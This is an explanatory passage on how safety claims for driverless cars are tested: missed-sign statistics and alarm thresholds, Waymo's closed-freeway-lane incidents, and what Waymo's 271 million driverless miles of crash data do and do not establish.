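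If one missed sign in 100 leads to a crash, there is an 89% chance that none of the 12 misses did. The team therefore has strong evidence against its claim, probably without any accident. At this rate of misses, the engineers would have waited about eight weeks on average for a crash.

A KPI for the share of signs detected would have fallen only from 99.998% to 99.994%, and a report that rounds to one decimal place would show 100.0% for both.

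The engineers still have to find out what happened. If all 12 misses came from one sign behind a branch, the misses were not independent and trimming the branch may solve the problem. If they came from 12 different towns, the network is probably at fault. Until the engineers know, they can restrict where the cars drive. They also need to set the alarm level carefully, because with an alarm at nine misses a week, a fleet exactly at the limit would trigger about one false alarm a year.

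Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes shows how a safety claim can fail without a crash. Sataua reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", although Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. If a safety case had claimed that the corrective action after the May incidents kept cars out of closed lanes, a single later entry would have refuted it. Checking a claim that allowed one entry per million freeway miles would require counts of both entries and miles driven.

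### What 271 million driverless miles establish

The largest body of field evidence about driverless cars is Waymo's. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
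|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Chance alone cannot explain these differences. If the human figures are exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85% for all injury crashes. It is wider for serious crashes, at about 85% to 99%, because only three occurred.

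The human figures are estimates, however. Waymo increased the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar result. Over 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police than human drivers did (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Injury crashes were 81% lower per mile (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes a limitation of the study: robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are inside to be injured. This probably does not explain most of the difference, because Waymo's data also show 82% fewer crashes in which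 an airbag deployed.

The evidence is therefore strong that Waymo's service as a whole has had far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers in its cities. It is much weaker for any one place or condition. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show a larger reduction in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%). The choice of crash type and benchmark can change which city looks best.

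Neither comparison shows whether the cars are safe on freeways. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and its cars made no driverless freeway trips during the IIHS study period. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The 82% reduction therefore does not contradict California's freeway ban.

The crash totals also provide little evidence about individual properties. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snowfall, so the data cannot show whether the cars are robust to snow-covered signs. The cars could also perform poorly in fog without changing the total much. If 1% of the miles were in fog and the cars had twice as many injury crashes there as human drivers, those crashes would make up about 20 of the 183, and the overall reduction would still be 82%. The totals do not show how controllable the cars are either, because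 remote staff can help when a car has a problem, and the data do not show how many crashes they prevented.

Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, adds that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so a car today may differ from those that drove many of the miles. If Waymo released a new version and relied only on that version's record, it would need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to support the claim that the version has fewer such crashes than human drivers. It would need another 271 million to support the claim that the version is at least as good as Waymo's record so far of one serious crash in about 90 million miles.

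Waymo uses its safety framework and safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses the crash comparison only after release, to check whether those methods worked.
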